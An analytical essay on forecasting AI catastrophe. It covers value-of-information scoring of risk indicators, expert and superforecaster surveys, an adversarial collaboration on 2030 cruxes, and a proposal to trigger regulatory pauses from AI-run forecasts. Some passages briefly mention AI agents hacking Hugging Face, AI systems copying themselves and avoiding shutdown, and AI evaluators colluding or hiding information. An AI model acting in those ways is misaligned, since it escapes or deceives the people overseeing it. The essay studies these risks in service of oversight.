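The researchers score an indicator by how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether it happens. If U is the final outcome and C is the indicator, the value of information is

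VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new forecast q and the old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 10% chance and an indicator a 20% chance. The forecast will rise to 30% if the indicator occurs and fall to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent, since 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%.

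| | Chance | New forecast | Distance from 10% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator occurs | 20% | 30% | 0.222 bits | 0.044 bits |
| Indicator does not occur | 80% | 5% | 0.024 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Value of information | | | | 0.064 bits |

A perfect indicator would reveal the outcome itself and be worth 0.469 bits to this forecaster. The indicator in the example is worth about 14% of that. McCaslin and colleagues report most of their results as percentages of this maximum, which makes it easier to compare people who start from very different forecasts.

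A dramatic event can score poorly because it is unlikely. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the forecast from 10% to 60% scores only 2.4% of the maximum. It would be a serious warning if it happened, but a forecaster who watches for it will probably learn almost nothing. Learning whether the US adopted both of the workshop's policies would score about 4% of the maximum.

The formula is reliable only when a person's answers are consistent. Suppose someone starts at 10%, then says the chance would be 20% whether or not the indicator occurs. The indicator makes no difference to this forecast, but the formula again gives about 14% of the maximum. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* deliberately accepts inconsistent answers, on the grounds that a question that changes someone's mind about the outcome is informative. Answering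 the question may be informative, but the score no longer measures what anyone would learn from the event. McCaslin and colleagues' survey instead asked people to revise inconsistent answers.

### What superforecasters and experts wanted to know

These were the best-scoring indicators in either group, as percentages of the maximum:

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
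| AI kills over a million people and experts think the response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high while safety efforts lag | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
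| Nobody has built an aligned artificial general intelligence | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts learned more from questions about alignment, and much more from questions about distant dates than from those about 2030. If the last event in the table occurred, experts would on average raise their forecasts of extinction by half, while superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The researchers suggest that superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system by 2070 as a sign that there would be no such system at all. The event would also occur if a system existed but was not aligned, so people who agree that it has occurred may still disagree about what it means.

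The samples are too small to support a ranking. One superforecaster gave the 2030 indicator about voting, movement and money a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the indicator came true. The question was worth 25% of the maximum for that person and about 0.5% on average for the other seven. The shortlist was also unreliable, because a question the researchers picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

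The institute's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular forecasting-platform questions with the same deadline. This is evidence that careful interviews help, although people don't usually write popular questions as indicators of extinction. A popular question about limits on computing power scored just 0.13%. The question could score this low even if forecasters expect limits to reduce the danger, because they may also expect governments to adopt limits only when the danger is high, and the two updates can nearly cancel out.

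A warning shot, such as developers having to disable a system that sought power, raises the same difficulty. The experts' average forecast of extinction would be more than twice as high if this happened as if it never did. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, Aldred said this surprised him. He agreed that a warning shot probably means that AI is dangerous, but pointed out that it could also frighten leaders into making AI safer. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the response even to a disaster on that scale would be insufficient.

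The researchers' follow-up survey shows that multiplying the separate effects of several indicators can greatly overstate their combined effect. Seven superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction for every combination of four high-scoring indicators. If all four occurred, their forecast would be 10.7 times its starting level. In the earlier survey, the average multipliers for the same indicators taken one at a time were 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplying them gives about 1,400, which would push even a 0.25% forecast far above 100%. A few extreme answers in the earlier averages explain part of the difference, but the indicators also overlap. If AI has killed a million people, for example, several of the others are less surprising.

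### Worried and unworried forecasters

The indicators might still be useful if they could settle the argument about AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. This was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

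For eight weeks, the skeptics and the worried participants debated online and in video calls, where each person had to summarize an opponent's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their forecasts. The organizers selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for about an hour's work each.

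The skeptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how seriously officials and the public had begun to take the risk, not to the skeptics' arguments. One moved from 21% to 18% because they expected the EU and the US to adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the danger. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, but the US still has no comparable federal law.

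Each group could explain the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Adversarial collaborations between scholars don't always change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of respondents said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The strongest near-term crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

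Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent person's expected update is zero, so if two people agree on the chance of an event, learning whether it happened cannot be expected to bring them closer together. They can expect to converge only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. Here is an invented pair:

| | Worried | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
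| Chance of the crux | 60% | 30% | |
| Forecast if it happens | 30% | 2.4% | 27.6 points |
| Forecast if it does not | 17.5% | 0.4% | 17.1 points |

The skeptic expects the gap to shrink to about 20 points, mostly because they think the event probably won't happen and the worried person will then lower their forecast. The worried person expects the gap to shrink by less than a point, because even if the event happened, the skeptic would change their forecast only a little. If the event has a 45% chance of happening, halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap is about 22 points.

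Rosenberg and colleagues give other reasons why the cruxes explained so little. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% also cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise to 1%. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked whether an AI system "resists being shut down", a worried person may picture it fighting off governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless technicality.

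The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. A policy forecast with a deadline in the next few years would depend much more on this disagreement than on whether AI will ever be dangerous.

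One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Updating on peers' views is sensible if the peers have seen evidence that the forecaster missed. But a forecaster who updates on an incident, and then again because colleagues updated on it, is counting it twice.

### What has happened to the indicators

None of the indicators with a 2030 deadline can fail before then, but some have already moved.

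| Indicator | Superforecasters' chance | Experts' chance | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods a year by themselves | 35% | 54% | Very probably met |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | On course |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that has sought power | 38% | 54% | Arguable |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 16% | 37% | No known case |
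| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6% | not asked | Has not happened |

AI agents that shop for their users are now on sale, so the purchasing indicator has almost certainly occurred. This should hardly change a superforecaster's forecast, because the question was worth only 0.02% of the maximum to superforecasters as a group. The experts, however, would multiply their forecast of extinction by 1.6 on average.

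The power-seeking indicator is harder to judge. It covers hacking, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then paused some of its training, but the indicator requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system, and a pause may not qualify. If it does, the superforecasters' answers imply that their forecasts should rise by a factor of 2.4 on average, and the experts' by a factor of 1.4.

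The incidents of 2026 don't resolve the METR crux, since an evaluator has to find that one system has all three abilities. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure what avoiding shutdown meant. An AI system might only need to keep spare copies with several cloud companies, or it might have to break into secure private computers, which is much harder. Which of these meanings applies could change the crux's probability more than a year of AI progress would.

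Earlier forecasts of technical progress were inaccurate. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The experts were closer, which is some reason to trust them more on how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, because progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for either group.

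### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Most indicators become useful only after something has happened. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts of a disaster instead of waiting for proof of a dangerous ability.

A government agency or an outside body would build several forecasting systems from different companies' AI models. These systems could read but not change every leading developer's code, training records and research notes. They would forecast specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months. To protect trade secrets, they would run in sealed environments, release only probabilities, and give their explanations only to regulators.

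If the probability of a disaster passed a set threshold, the developer would have to pause. People would then audit its work, and the developer could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck doesn't settle on a threshold but says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

The forecasts need resolution criteria as precise as those of a betting market. In one example, OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators estimate the chance that the model contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

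Regulators watching for several disasters also need a rule for combining their probabilities. Abaluck suggests that they might use the highest one. If three independent disasters each have a 4% chance, the highest probability is 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%. Only the second figure exceeds a 10% threshold.

It is not yet clear whether AI systems can make these forecasts well. Abaluck finds that the best language models of 2025–26 forecast better than those of 2024 and about as well as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. The human forecasts all come from July 2024, so comparing them with the newer models relies on older models to link the two periods. The evaluators would have inside information, and Abaluck wants them to prove its value first on frequent events such as release dates and test scores. Abaluck also wants superforecasters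 to supplement the evaluators until the two groups are equally accurate.

A forecast that triggers a policy changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 12% if development continues and 2% if regulators impose a pause, and that they impose one when the forecast risk reaches 10%.

| Published forecast | Response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Development continues | 12% |
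| 10% or higher | Pause | 2% |

If an evaluator publishes a risk of 12%, development pauses and the risk falls to 2%. If it publishes 2%, development continues and the risk is 12%, so no forecast of what will actually happen can be right. Abaluck avoids this by having evaluators forecast what the risk would be if current research continued. They can then correctly publish 12% even though the pause will prevent most of that risk.

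If every forecast above 10% leads to a pause, the forecasts that matter most can't be scored. The condition of a 12% forecast, for example, would never come true, so nobody would find out whether the forecast was accurate. Regulators would build up a record only for the forecasts that led them to do nothing. A good record of forecasting frequent minor events would help, but skill at predicting a model's test scores may not carry over to predicting a biological disaster.

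The condition can also mislead regulators about when to end a pause. Suppose half of all paused projects are dangerous, with a 20% risk of disaster if they resume, and half are fairly safe, with a 2% risk. Resuming a project chosen at random carries an 11% risk. But if audits catch most of the dangerous projects, so that regulators let 10% of them and 90% of the safe ones resume, the risk among projects that resume is only 3.8%.

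An evaluator asked for the chance of disaster "if the project resumes" could correctly answer 3.8%. If regulators skipped the audit because of that number, they would be accepting the 11% risk. As with the workshop's two policies, the conditional probability depends on the reasons for the decision. To inform a decision about skipping the audit, the evaluator would need to estimate the risk if regulators ordered the project to resume today, whatever an audit might find.

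Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how each possible policy would change the risk. Because those estimates depend heavily on policy details, Abaluck proposes using simpler forecasts to show that some action is needed, though they would not show which action to take.

Developers would also respond to the threshold. Some might become more careful to keep their forecasts low, as the policy intends. Others might hide their riskiest research, which Abaluck would punish with fines, loss of permission to train models and, in serious cases, criminal charges. AI systems could also hide information or collude with the evaluators. Keeping the evaluators' identities secret and using models from several companies would make collusion harder, but models trained on similar data could still make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.
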